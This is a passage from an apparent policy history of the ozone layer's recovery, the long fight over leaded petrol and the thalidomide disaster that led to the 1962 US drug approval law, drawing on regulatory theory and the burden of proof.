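In its 2022 full assessment, the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel expected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next edition is already public, and the panel will release the full report at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The full report will also cover how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

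The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA scientists calculate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their peak level of 2000.

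An exemption in the treaty has created a more lasting problem. Companies may still produce ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, which is raw material for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of it would escape and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that both assumptions were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, as Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports. At current rates this would delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. Without the delay, the study's recovery date would be around 2066, whereas the panel gives 2040 for the world outside the polar regions. The two evidently measure recovery differently, so only the length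 of the delay is comparable. The treaty permits these emissions, so the parties would have to change the exemption to stop them.

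## Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who later led the development of CFCs, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped car engines from knocking. Before any filling station had sold it, scientists warned that it would poison people. But the United States had no binding national limit on lead in petrol until the 1970s, when cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

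### Why refiners added lead

Petrol engines are more efficient when the piston compresses the mixture of fuel and air more strongly before it burns. With poor fuel, part of the compressed mixture explodes by itself instead of burning smoothly. This makes a metallic knock, wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knocking. Tetraethyl lead raises the rating because it breaks down in the hot cylinder into tiny particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the reactions that cause the explosion. The lead then leaves through the exhaust as fine dust.

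Two to four grams of the lead additive were enough to treat a gallon of petrol and cost about a cent. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), a history of the additive, Midgley, who had discovered the effect of lead, calculated in 1923 that General Motors (GM) could take a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year. Kovarik also describes several alternatives, including petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol, which resisted knocking equally well. Some two dozen countries used such blends. Two months before his discovery, Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that lead was the only material available.

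This claim was false, but it is less clear that alcohol could have competed on price. Midgley had put the cost of making it from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company put it at 10 to 20 cents in a 1925 letter. At the higher price, lead was by far the cheaper way to stop knocking. Lead was also more profitable for GM, which could patent its use in fuel.

### The deaths of 1924 and the study that followed

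In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman, Pierre du Pont, whether the company had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923. GM also paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that the Bureau had to submit its drafts for approval to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive.

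In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within days, and about 35 others had severe symptoms. Counts of deaths that include GM's and DuPont's plants range from about a dozen to at least nineteen. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines then published its animal study, which found little danger to the public. Critics objected that the experimenters had used too few animals for too short a time, and had ventilated the cages so well that lead dust could not collect.

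Cumming invited the companies and health experts to a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Nobody disputed that the concentrated liquid had killed workers, but the participants disagreed about who had to produce evidence on the diluted fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and several colleagues wanted the companies to show that it was safe. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, who called the additive an "apparent gift of God", asked whether the country should give up a way of saving petrol because some animals had died in some experiments. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from the previous month in which Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

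Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and relied on a study of 252 drivers, garage workers, filling-station attendants and factory workers in Ohio, which found abnormal red blood cells in some of them but no obvious lead poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel. The study included no children, and it could not have detected an illness that takes three years or more to develop, because leaded petrol had not been on sale that long. The committee knew its sample was small and its time short. It warned that wider use might create very different conditions and asked the government to continue the research, which the Public Health Service never did.

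The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and Ethyl accepted the limit voluntarily. No federal agency had the power to make it binding. The local bans did not last, and within a few years most American petrol contained lead.

The Bayway deaths closely fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They led to local bans within days but not to a national law, partly because the companies separated the risk to factory workers from the risk to motorists. The companies could make the factories safer, and they could truthfully say that nobody had yet seen a motorist fall ill.

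### The Kehoe standard

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whom GM had asked to study its poisoned workers, told the 1925 conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions. Under what historians call the Kehoe standard, a product stays on sale until its critics prove that it does harm. DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs fifty years later.

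Critics could rarely obtain such proof because the industry paid for nearly all the research. GM, DuPont and Ethyl gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed while serving as Ethyl's medical director. In 1943 an independent doctor, Randolph Byers, reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning. Kovarik writes that industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it. Byers did not continue the work.

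Kehoe based his main argument on a comparison between workers who handled the additive and others at the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead in the body was normal and could not be very harmful. When critics pointed out that everybody in the plant was exposed to the fumes, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. He came to believe that people had always absorbed lead, that the body excreted as much as it took in, and that lead was harmless below a threshold. He put this threshold at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults, about the level at which doctors could see symptoms.

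Kehoe was right that most people absorbed more lead from food than from air, and the EPA later accepted this for adults. But he wrongly treated a common level as a safe one. The Mexican farmers' food and utensils also contained lead, so the farmers, like the workers in Ohio, had been exposed.

Companies could therefore manufacture doubt without falsifying data, by paying for real measurements, choosing the questions, and insisting that any remaining uncertainty counted in their favour. This strategy won over regulators. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop describing leaded petrol as dangerous. In 1959 the Public Health Service agreed to raise the voluntary limit to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon, although it had done none of the long-term research that the 1926 committee had requested. Tobacco companies, and later fossil fuel companies, used similar methods.

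### Patterson's estimate of natural lead

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject while trying to calculate the age of the Earth. He had to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, water, clothing and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In a 1965 article in *Archives of Environmental Health*, he estimated how much lead people would contain if their surroundings held only the lead that rocks release naturally, and concluded that typical Americans had about 100 times as much. Patterson and his colleagues later supported this estimate with measurements of ancient human remains, deep-sea sediments and Greenland ice. Needleman and Gee put the final figure at about 600 times the pre-industrial level.

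Patterson's estimate concerned exposure, and his further claim that large numbers of people were slightly ill was mostly inference. But the estimate removed the basis of Kehoe's argument, because it implied that none of Kehoe's subjects had a natural amount of lead in their bodies. The margin of safety was also small, since Americans in the early 1970s typically had between 10 and 40 µg/dL of lead in their blood, and symptoms could appear at 50 or 60.

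Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing the article so that others could demolish it. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl's representatives then offered Patterson research funding in return for favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his institute asked his head of department to dismiss him. No formal inquiry into his work followed, and he kept his post and found other funding. In 1978 he served on a National Research Council panel on lead and wrote a dissent calling for stronger action.

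### Catalytic converters and the rule of 1973

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel. GM preferred to meet this requirement with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe in which platinum speeds up the reactions that turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it could ask for unleaded petrol without damaging its own business.

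The Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if it damaged emission controls or if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The agency used both grounds. In January 1973 it required the sale of petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, for cars with converters. Leaded petrol, which could contain up to 4 grams per gallon, remained available for older cars. At the end of that year, the agency issued a separate health rule that limited the lead in a refinery's total output to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon within five years, compared with about 2.2 grams at the time.

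Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the health rule as young EPA employees, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that they first tried to link a particular concentration of lead in the air to a dangerous level in the blood. Independent scientists objected that the equation they used did not separate petrol from paint, food and other sources. The EPA then argued more broadly that car exhaust contaminated the dust near busy roads, and that children swallowed this dust, which added to the lead they absorbed from everything else. The agency thought Patterson was probably right but decided not to rely on his studies, because they did not show how much harm came from a given amount of lead in petrol, and because the rule might have been struck down if the industry had discredited him in court.

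Other parts of the government opposed the health rule, including the Departments of Commerce; Transportation; and Health, Education and Welfare. Many public health specialists worried that it would divert attention from lead paint, which caused the most severe poisonings. Then the Arab oil embargo of October 1973 caused long queues at filling stations. The EPA calculated that removing lead from petrol would require 30,000 more barrels of oil a day, but industry claimed in a *New York Times* advertisement that it would require one million.

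According to Kingdon's theory, this was a bad moment for the proposal. It went ahead because the Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA, and on 28 October a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. Bridbord and Hanson call the rule a clear example of science affecting policy, but they also say it might have failed without this lawsuit and the support of John Sawhill, a senior official in the White House budget office.

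### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Ethyl, DuPont and other companies challenged the health rule, and in December 1974 two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, set it aside. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The companies had argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable, and that the harm had to come from petrol lead alone. The court rejected all three arguments.

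Judge Skelly Wright reasoned from the ordinary meaning of the word "endanger". A hurricane endangers a town even if it changes course and does no damage. A law against danger must therefore allow the regulator to act before anyone is hurt. The law also set no minimum probability, because danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity. A small chance of a very serious harm or a larger chance of a lesser one could justify a rule. The EPA had found a "significant risk" of widespread lead poisoning, which Wright considered sufficient to justify regulation.

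The court also allowed the EPA to consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. Once in the blood, lead from petrol has the same effects as lead from paint, so the EPA could probably never have regulated leaded petrol if it had needed to prove that petrol alone made children ill. Wright treated risk assessment as partly a policy judgement, which the agency could make if it explained its reasons and had some rational basis in the evidence.

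A commentary in Environmental Law Reporter (2011) objected that Wright had played down how unusual this kind of prediction was to fit it into normal judicial review. The narrow majority suggests that the point was open to reasonable dispute. Congress settled it the year after the decision by rewriting several parts of the Act to cover pollution that regulators may reasonably expect to endanger the public. The EPA later had to apply this endangerment standard to CFCs and greenhouse gases. The decision reversed much of the Kehoe standard. The EPA still had to produce evidence, but it no longer had to wait for proof of harm.

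### Children's teeth and a national blood survey

Some of the strongest evidence came after the rule. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, wanted to know whether lead affected children who had never seemed ill. Blood tests mainly show recent exposure, but teeth accumulate lead over years, so he asked schoolchildren in two towns near Boston for the milk teeth they shed. He and his colleagues obtained teeth from more than 2,000 children, then tested 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low levels. The examiners did not know which group each child was in.

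The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. The children with more lead had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the others, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for factors such as the mother's intelligence and the parents' education. Teachers, who rated 2,146 of the children without knowing their lead levels, reported more distraction and disorder in those with more lead. Losing a few IQ points makes little difference to one child but matters more across a population. If IQ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, lowering everyone's score by five points roughly doubles the number below 70.

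The study could not prove cause and effect, because lead exposure is correlated with poverty and no statistical adjustment for this is perfect. It also could not show whether the lead came from petrol or paint. Scientists who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of mishandling his data, but the EPA's scientific advisers accepted his conclusion after he reanalysed the data. In 1991 two psychologists formally accused him of misconduct. A hearing at the University of Pittsburgh in 1992 and a federal review in 1994 found no misconduct, though Needleman had to publish a correction about how he had selected the children. Kovarik says the inquiry vindicated his methods, which is a little too generous. Needleman's conclusion has lasted because many other studies found the same effect. A 2005 pooled analysis of seven groups of children linked a rise in blood lead from under 1 to 10 µg/dL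 with a loss of about six IQ points.

The second American National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II) supplied the missing evidence linking lead in people's blood to petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 government scientists took blood from nearly 10,000 people across the country. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the same journal in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by 37 per cent, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL, while the lead used in petrol had fallen by about half. The two declined closely together, even from season to season. Blood lead fell in both sexes, among black and white people, and in cities and the countryside, so the removal of old paint from city housing could not explain the decline.

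Regulation had made the survey close to an experiment. Sales of unleaded petrol were growing because new cars had catalytic converters, and scientists could measure how the lead in people's blood changed over the same period. Regulators could not have obtained this evidence if they had waited for it before acting. The result also suggested that petrol contributed far more to blood lead than the industry had claimed.

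### From proposed relaxation to the 1996 ban

The 1973 rule limited the average amount of lead in all the petrol a refinery made, so a refinery that sold half its petrol unleaded could put a full gram in each leaded gallon and still meet an average of 0.5 grams. In early 1982, as part of the Reagan administration's deregulation programme, the EPA proposed relaxing or abolishing the limits. Public health groups objected, and the agency already knew the NHANES II results. In October it tightened the rule instead, setting a limit of 1.10 grams in each leaded gallon and narrowing the exemptions for small refiners. When small refiners challenged the new rule, the appeals court accepted the link between petrol and blood lead and said the evidence would justify a complete ban (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983).

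The EPA's economists then calculated what a much stricter limit would be worth. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated the effects of a limit of 0.10 grams per leaded gallon. Their figures for 1986, in 1983 dollars, were these:

| Effect in 1986 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults, with fewer heart attacks and strokes | 5.90 |
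| Lower car maintenance costs | 0.91 |
| Medical care and special education for children | 0.60 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 0.22 |
| Better fuel economy | 0.19 |
| Total benefits | 7.82 |
| Extra refining costs | 0.61 |

The largest benefit, from lower blood pressure, was also the least certain because the research was new. EPA asked for further comments on it when it announced the limit. Even without it, benefits were still about three times costs. The figure for children was probably too low, since it included treatment and teaching but not the loss of IQ in children who needed neither. The analysis also changed the politics of the issue, because an administration that wanted to reduce the cost of regulation now had a calculation by its own economists that supported a stricter rule.

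The EPA adopted the limit in March 1985. Refineries had to reduce lead from 1.10 to 0.50 grams per leaded gallon by July and to 0.10 by January 1986. Tradable credits made this short timetable easier to meet. Since late 1982, refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed had been able to sell the difference to those that could not yet comply. From 1985, refineries could also save credits for use until the end of 1987. Refineries with modern equipment therefore cut their lead first and earned money from the credits, while older ones bought credits until they had installed the equipment they needed.

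The EPA considered a complete ban in 1985 but did not adopt one. Some old engines needed a little lead to protect their valves, and farmers worried about their tractors. At a congressman's request, the auditing office of Congress investigated the effect on farm machinery (GAO 1986). Leaded fuel had fallen to 0.6 per cent of petrol sales by 1995, and a ban on its sale for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996.

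The average American child's blood lead fell from 13.7 µg/dL in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Cutting lead in petrol was probably the main reason for the rapid early fall, though cutting it in paint and food cans also contributed. *MTBE* (McGarity, 2019) describes how a common substitute for lead in petrol leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater.

### Japan, Britain and Europe

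Japan acted fastest, on weaker evidence. In 1970 a group of doctors reported high lead levels in people living near a busy junction in Tokyo. Later tests did not confirm widespread poisoning there, but the government had already told refiners to halve the lead in petrol. By 1975 nearly all regular petrol in Japan was unleaded. The false alarm led to regulation partly because Japan, like the United States, was about to require much cleaner exhausts.

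In 1971 medical advisers in Britain and officials in Germany were worried about the amount of lead in the air, and both governments decided to reduce it. Germany cut the limit for lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Britain planned to reach 0.4 by 1976 but postponed the date. Nigel Haigh, in a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, suggests that Britain may have delayed because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives.

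British policy changed abruptly in 1983. A well-funded campaign, CLEAR, had publicised the research on lead's effects on children, and an election was approaching. When a royal commission recommended unleaded petrol for all new cars, the government accepted within half an hour. Britain then needed the agreement of the other members of the European Community. Germany supported the change because it wanted catalytic converters, which need unleaded petrol, to reduce the pollution that was damaging its forests. A 1985 directive required unleaded petrol to be on sale in every member state by October 1989, and the European Union banned most leaded petrol from 2000. Haigh considers it pure chance that the concerns about children and forests arose together, and doubts that the directive would have passed so quickly without both.

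### The last countries to stop

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, dates the peak of leaded petrol to the 1970s and 1980s, when virtually all countries used it. As richer countries stopped using it, producers sold more of the lead additive elsewhere. In 2010 former executives of the British manufacturer, Associated Octel, faced a bribery scandal over payments to officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep those countries buying the additive.

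In 2002 the UN Environment Programme helped start the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, in which governments, oil companies and campaign groups worked to end the use of leaded petrol. The partnership worked without a treaty, testing blood, advising refineries and persuading governments to adopt their own rules. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

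A treaty was less necessary than for CFCs because most lead falls close to the road. A country that bans leaded petrol protects its own children whatever its neighbours do. This should have made action easier, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory would predict quick action once governments knew of the harm and had cheap substitutes. The long delay is better explained by who paid and who benefited within each country. Refineries, often owned by the state, had to pay for new equipment, while the benefits went to children whose injuries nobody could see.

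### How much the converter explains

The catalytic converter did more than health evidence to bring unleaded petrol to American filling stations. It created a large market for the fuel and set car makers against additive makers. Stigler's theory allows for this exception because one powerful industry stood to gain from a rule that hurt another. DuPont had a substitute in view when it gave up CFCs, but it had none for lead. Needleman recalled a DuPont employee telling him over dinner that the company's economists had advised against spending $100 million to find one. The account comes from an opponent years later, but it is consistent with DuPont's decision to fight in court.

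Converters alone would have phased out leaded petrol slowly, because they affected only new cars. Leaded fuel still made up 40 per cent of American petrol sales in 1985, ten years after converters became common. The health evidence led the EPA to cut the lead in that fuel by over 90 per cent in less than a year. Drivers were also putting cheaper leaded fuel in cars with converters, which EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) named as a major reason for the new limit.

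Germany is the best test of whether health concerns alone could lead to regulation. Its limits of 1972 and 1976 cut the lead in petrol by about three-quarters from the usual 0.6 grams per litre, before German cars had catalytic converters and before Needleman's study. Health concerns could therefore produce a deep cut without help from the car industry. But neither Germany nor Britain moved to unleaded petrol until converters, or the prospect of them, gave governments a second reason to act.

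Small aircraft with piston engines have no catalytic converters, and most still use leaded fuel. They are now the largest source of lead in the air in the United States. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that their lead emissions endanger public health, fifty years after it reached the same conclusion about cars. Unleaded replacements exist, but aviation authorities must be sure that they work safely in engines that need high octane. A 2024 law protects the supply of leaded fuel at American airports until the end of 2030, or until an airport offers an approved unleaded fuel that nearly all piston aircraft can use.

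## Thalidomide and the approval of medicines

Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades because its critics could not prove that it did harm. Since 1938, by contrast, American law has required drug makers to produce evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This rule kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961, while women in other countries took it during pregnancy and gave birth to thousands of children with malformed limbs. Congress passed a stricter law in October 1962, eleven months after doctors identified thalidomide as the cause of the malformations.

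### The elixir of 1937

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical related to antifreeze. John Swann, a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the company tested the mixture for taste and colour but not for toxicity. No law required toxicity tests. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died. According to the FDA, almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the remaining bottles and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency's legal case against the company was that it had mislabelled the product as an "elixir", which was supposed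 to contain alcohol.

Congress had been debating a new drug law since 1933. By 1937 legislators had settled most of their disagreements, but the bill had stalled (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). After the deaths, they added a requirement that companies test new drugs for safety, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in June 1938.

The Act had two weaknesses. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object to its application within sixty days. The Act also exempted drugs that companies sent to doctors for trials, and hardly anyone supervised these trials.

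### Kefauver's bill

In 1959 Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the high price of medicines. Witnesses also told his subcommittee that many new drugs did not work. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) quotes a former medical director of a drug company, who said the trouble with the industry's claims about research was that companies "market so many of their failures". A company could slightly alter an existing drug, patent the result and advertise it heavily before doctors learned that it was no better.

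Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that would have limited drug patents and required proof that drugs worked. The drug industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced much of the bill with weaker text that administration officials had helped negotiate without telling Kefauver.

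### What Kelsey asked for

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, had launched the drug in 1957, and it was eventually sold in more than 40 countries as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness. A fatal overdose seemed almost impossible, which was an advantage over barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time.

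The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed every new drug application in the country. Kelsey found that Merrell had sent mostly doctors' testimonials instead of clinical data. The company also had too little evidence on long-term use, although people might take a sedative every night for years. Her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, objected to the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose. "No other substance can make that claim," he wrote, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

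Kelsey told Merrell its application was incomplete. This stopped the sixty-day clock, which started again when the company sent more data. She rejected the second set of studies too. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition in the hands and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell had not mentioned this side effect and later said it had not known about it, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*.

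Kelsey then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had not heard of any deformed children, but a drug that damaged adult nerves might also damage a fetus, and she knew from her wartime research that drugs could cross the placenta. A memo of 26 September 1961, quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), records that she explained this concern to Merrell's representative, who wanted the drug on sale by Christmas. Merrell complained to her superiors, but they supported her.

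As WETA explains, Kelsey objected that Merrell had not shown thalidomide to be safe. She did not necessarily believe that it was dangerous. Because the company had the burden of proof, she could hold the drug back without evidence that it harmed a fetus.

Scholars disagree about how much this success depended on Kelsey herself. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, attributes it to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should rely on. Warsh (2018) follows the political scientist Daniel Carpenter in stressing that she belonged to a team that was applying new professional standards. Both accounts are partly right. Kelsey's colleagues helped her resist Merrell, but the FDA had approved Merrell's cholesterol drug MER/29 in 1960. The drug caused cataracts, and Merrell withdrew it in 1962 after the FDA discovered that the company had falsified its animal data.

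### Lenz and McBride

Thalidomide can cause phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are stunted or missing, so that a hand may grow directly from the shoulder. The drug does this damage during roughly two weeks early in pregnancy, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a very early case in which a Grünenthal employee brought samples home for his wife, who gave birth to a daughter without ears on Christmas Day 1956.

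No one made the connection publicly for almost five more years. Most doctors saw only one or two affected babies, West Germany had no national register of birth defects, and some people blamed fallout from nuclear tests. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, began asking mothers in detail about everything they had taken while pregnant. In mid-November 1961 he warned Grünenthal that thalidomide was the likely cause, and the company withdrew the drug later that month after a newspaper reported his suspicion. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had independently reached the same conclusion. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December, he reported severe abnormalities in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5 per cent of babies generally.

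Neither doctor had run a controlled study, but their evidence was persuasive because phocomelia was extremely rare and appeared within eight months of exposure. Unlike harm from lead, the injury was visible at birth, and a doctor could ask the mother what she had taken.

### From a leak to a law

The discovery did not immediately help Kefauver. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. In April Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had seen affected children in Europe, described them to Kelsey. Taussig later testified before Congress. A few newspapers mentioned the subject, but coverage soon faded. The Judiciary Committee weakened the bill in June, seven months after Lenz's warning.

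Kefauver's staff then gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page on 15 July. Newspapers across the country followed. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have the drug at home, because Merrell had distributed it widely for what it called trials. According to Seidman, 1,200 doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. The law did not require the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA eventually identified 17 affected children in the United States. About ten of their mothers had taken Merrell's tablets, and the others had obtained the drug abroad.

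The Senate passed a strengthened bill without opposition on 23 August, less than six weeks after the article. According to the FDA, it included provisions the agency had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The FDA also notes that Kefauver's provisions on prices, his original purpose, did not survive. The industry thus avoided the part of the bill that most directly threatened its profits, as Stigler's theory would predict, but had to accept expensive new testing rules.

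Peltzman, a critic of the law, also doubts that it would have passed without thalidomide. However, the disaster does not quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because members of Congress had heard Taussig's testimony weeks before most Americans knew of the danger. Kefauver's staff created the public event by choosing when to release the story.

### What the 1962 law changed

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, named after Kefauver and Oren Harris, the bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives, revised the 1938 Act as follows:

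| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| If the FDA does not act | The company may sell the drug | The company may not sell the drug |
| Trials on patients | Exempt from review | The company first submits animal results and a plan; patients must normally consent |
| Prescription drug advertising | Federal Trade Commission | FDA |

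Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. The law defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and the FDA came to interpret it as requiring randomised trials. In these trials, researchers randomly choose which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo or another treatment, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The amendments thus extended the maker's burden of proof and raised the standard for meeting it. They also required FDA approval before sale, which some proposals for regulating AI models have borrowed.

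The best-known part of the law, the effectiveness rule, did not address the harm that prompted the law. Thalidomide was an effective sedative and could have passed a trial of whether it helped people sleep. Such a trial would have revealed the birth defects only if it included women in early pregnancy. The rules on trials were much more relevant, since they could have prevented Merrell from distributing millions of tablets with almost no supervision. The effectiveness rule came from Kefauver's hearings on the cost of useless drugs. As Kingdon's theory predicts, advocates used the attention given to one problem to pass a proposal they had prepared for another.

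### Britain and West Germany

The number of victims did not determine how fast governments acted. West Germany did not move first, although several thousand affected children were born there, compared with several hundred in Britain. Its first comprehensive medicines law, passed in May 1961, only required companies to register their products. An amendment in 1964 made them submit reports of their tests. A law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness before approval passed only in 1976 and took effect in 1978.

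Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. It had no legal power, but companies agreed not to market new drugs without its clearance. Britain required formal proof of effectiveness only when the Medicines Act 1968 came into operation in 1971 (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*). The delay in protection was shorter than the delay in binding regulation, because British experts were already reviewing new drugs for safety under the voluntary system.

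All three countries knew about the disaster, but only the United States had a bill that a Senate subcommittee had spent years preparing, and an agency that had already refused the drug and could say which powers it lacked. The comparison cannot show whether the bill or the agency mattered more. After the events of 1937, Congress passed a law within eight months because a bill was nearly ready, even though the FDA then had no power to approve or refuse drugs. No national law followed the leaded petrol deaths of 1924, when there was neither a bill nor an agency with the necessary authority. A draft bill therefore seems to have mattered more to the speed of legislation than existing powers did, although the agency's powers spared most American children.

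The American government also had an easier decision because thalidomide had never been on general sale in the United States. Blocking it cost one company its expected profits and deprived patients of a sedative for which they had alternatives. Collingridge argued that a technology is easier to control at this stage, before it is widely used.

### Did the law cost more than it saved?

The number of new drugs fell sharply after 1962. Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that no company had previously sold. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he used this equation:

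nₜ = a + bXₜ₋₂ + cPₜ₋₂ − kNₜ₋₁

Here n is the number of new drugs in year t, X measures how many prescriptions pharmacies had sold around two years earlier, P measures spending on doctors in the same period, and N is the number of drugs that companies had already introduced. The other letters are constants. Peltzman assumed that companies develop more drugs when the market is growing and fewer when it already has many drugs. He fitted the equation to data from 1948 to 1962, where it accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, and then used it to predict about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was about 25 a year lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

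A fall in the number of new drugs would be welcome if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs would have dropped once doctors had used them. He compared sales and prices soon after each drug's introduction with those a few years later and found little sign of such a drop. He concluded that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they saved only $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their purchases of medicines.

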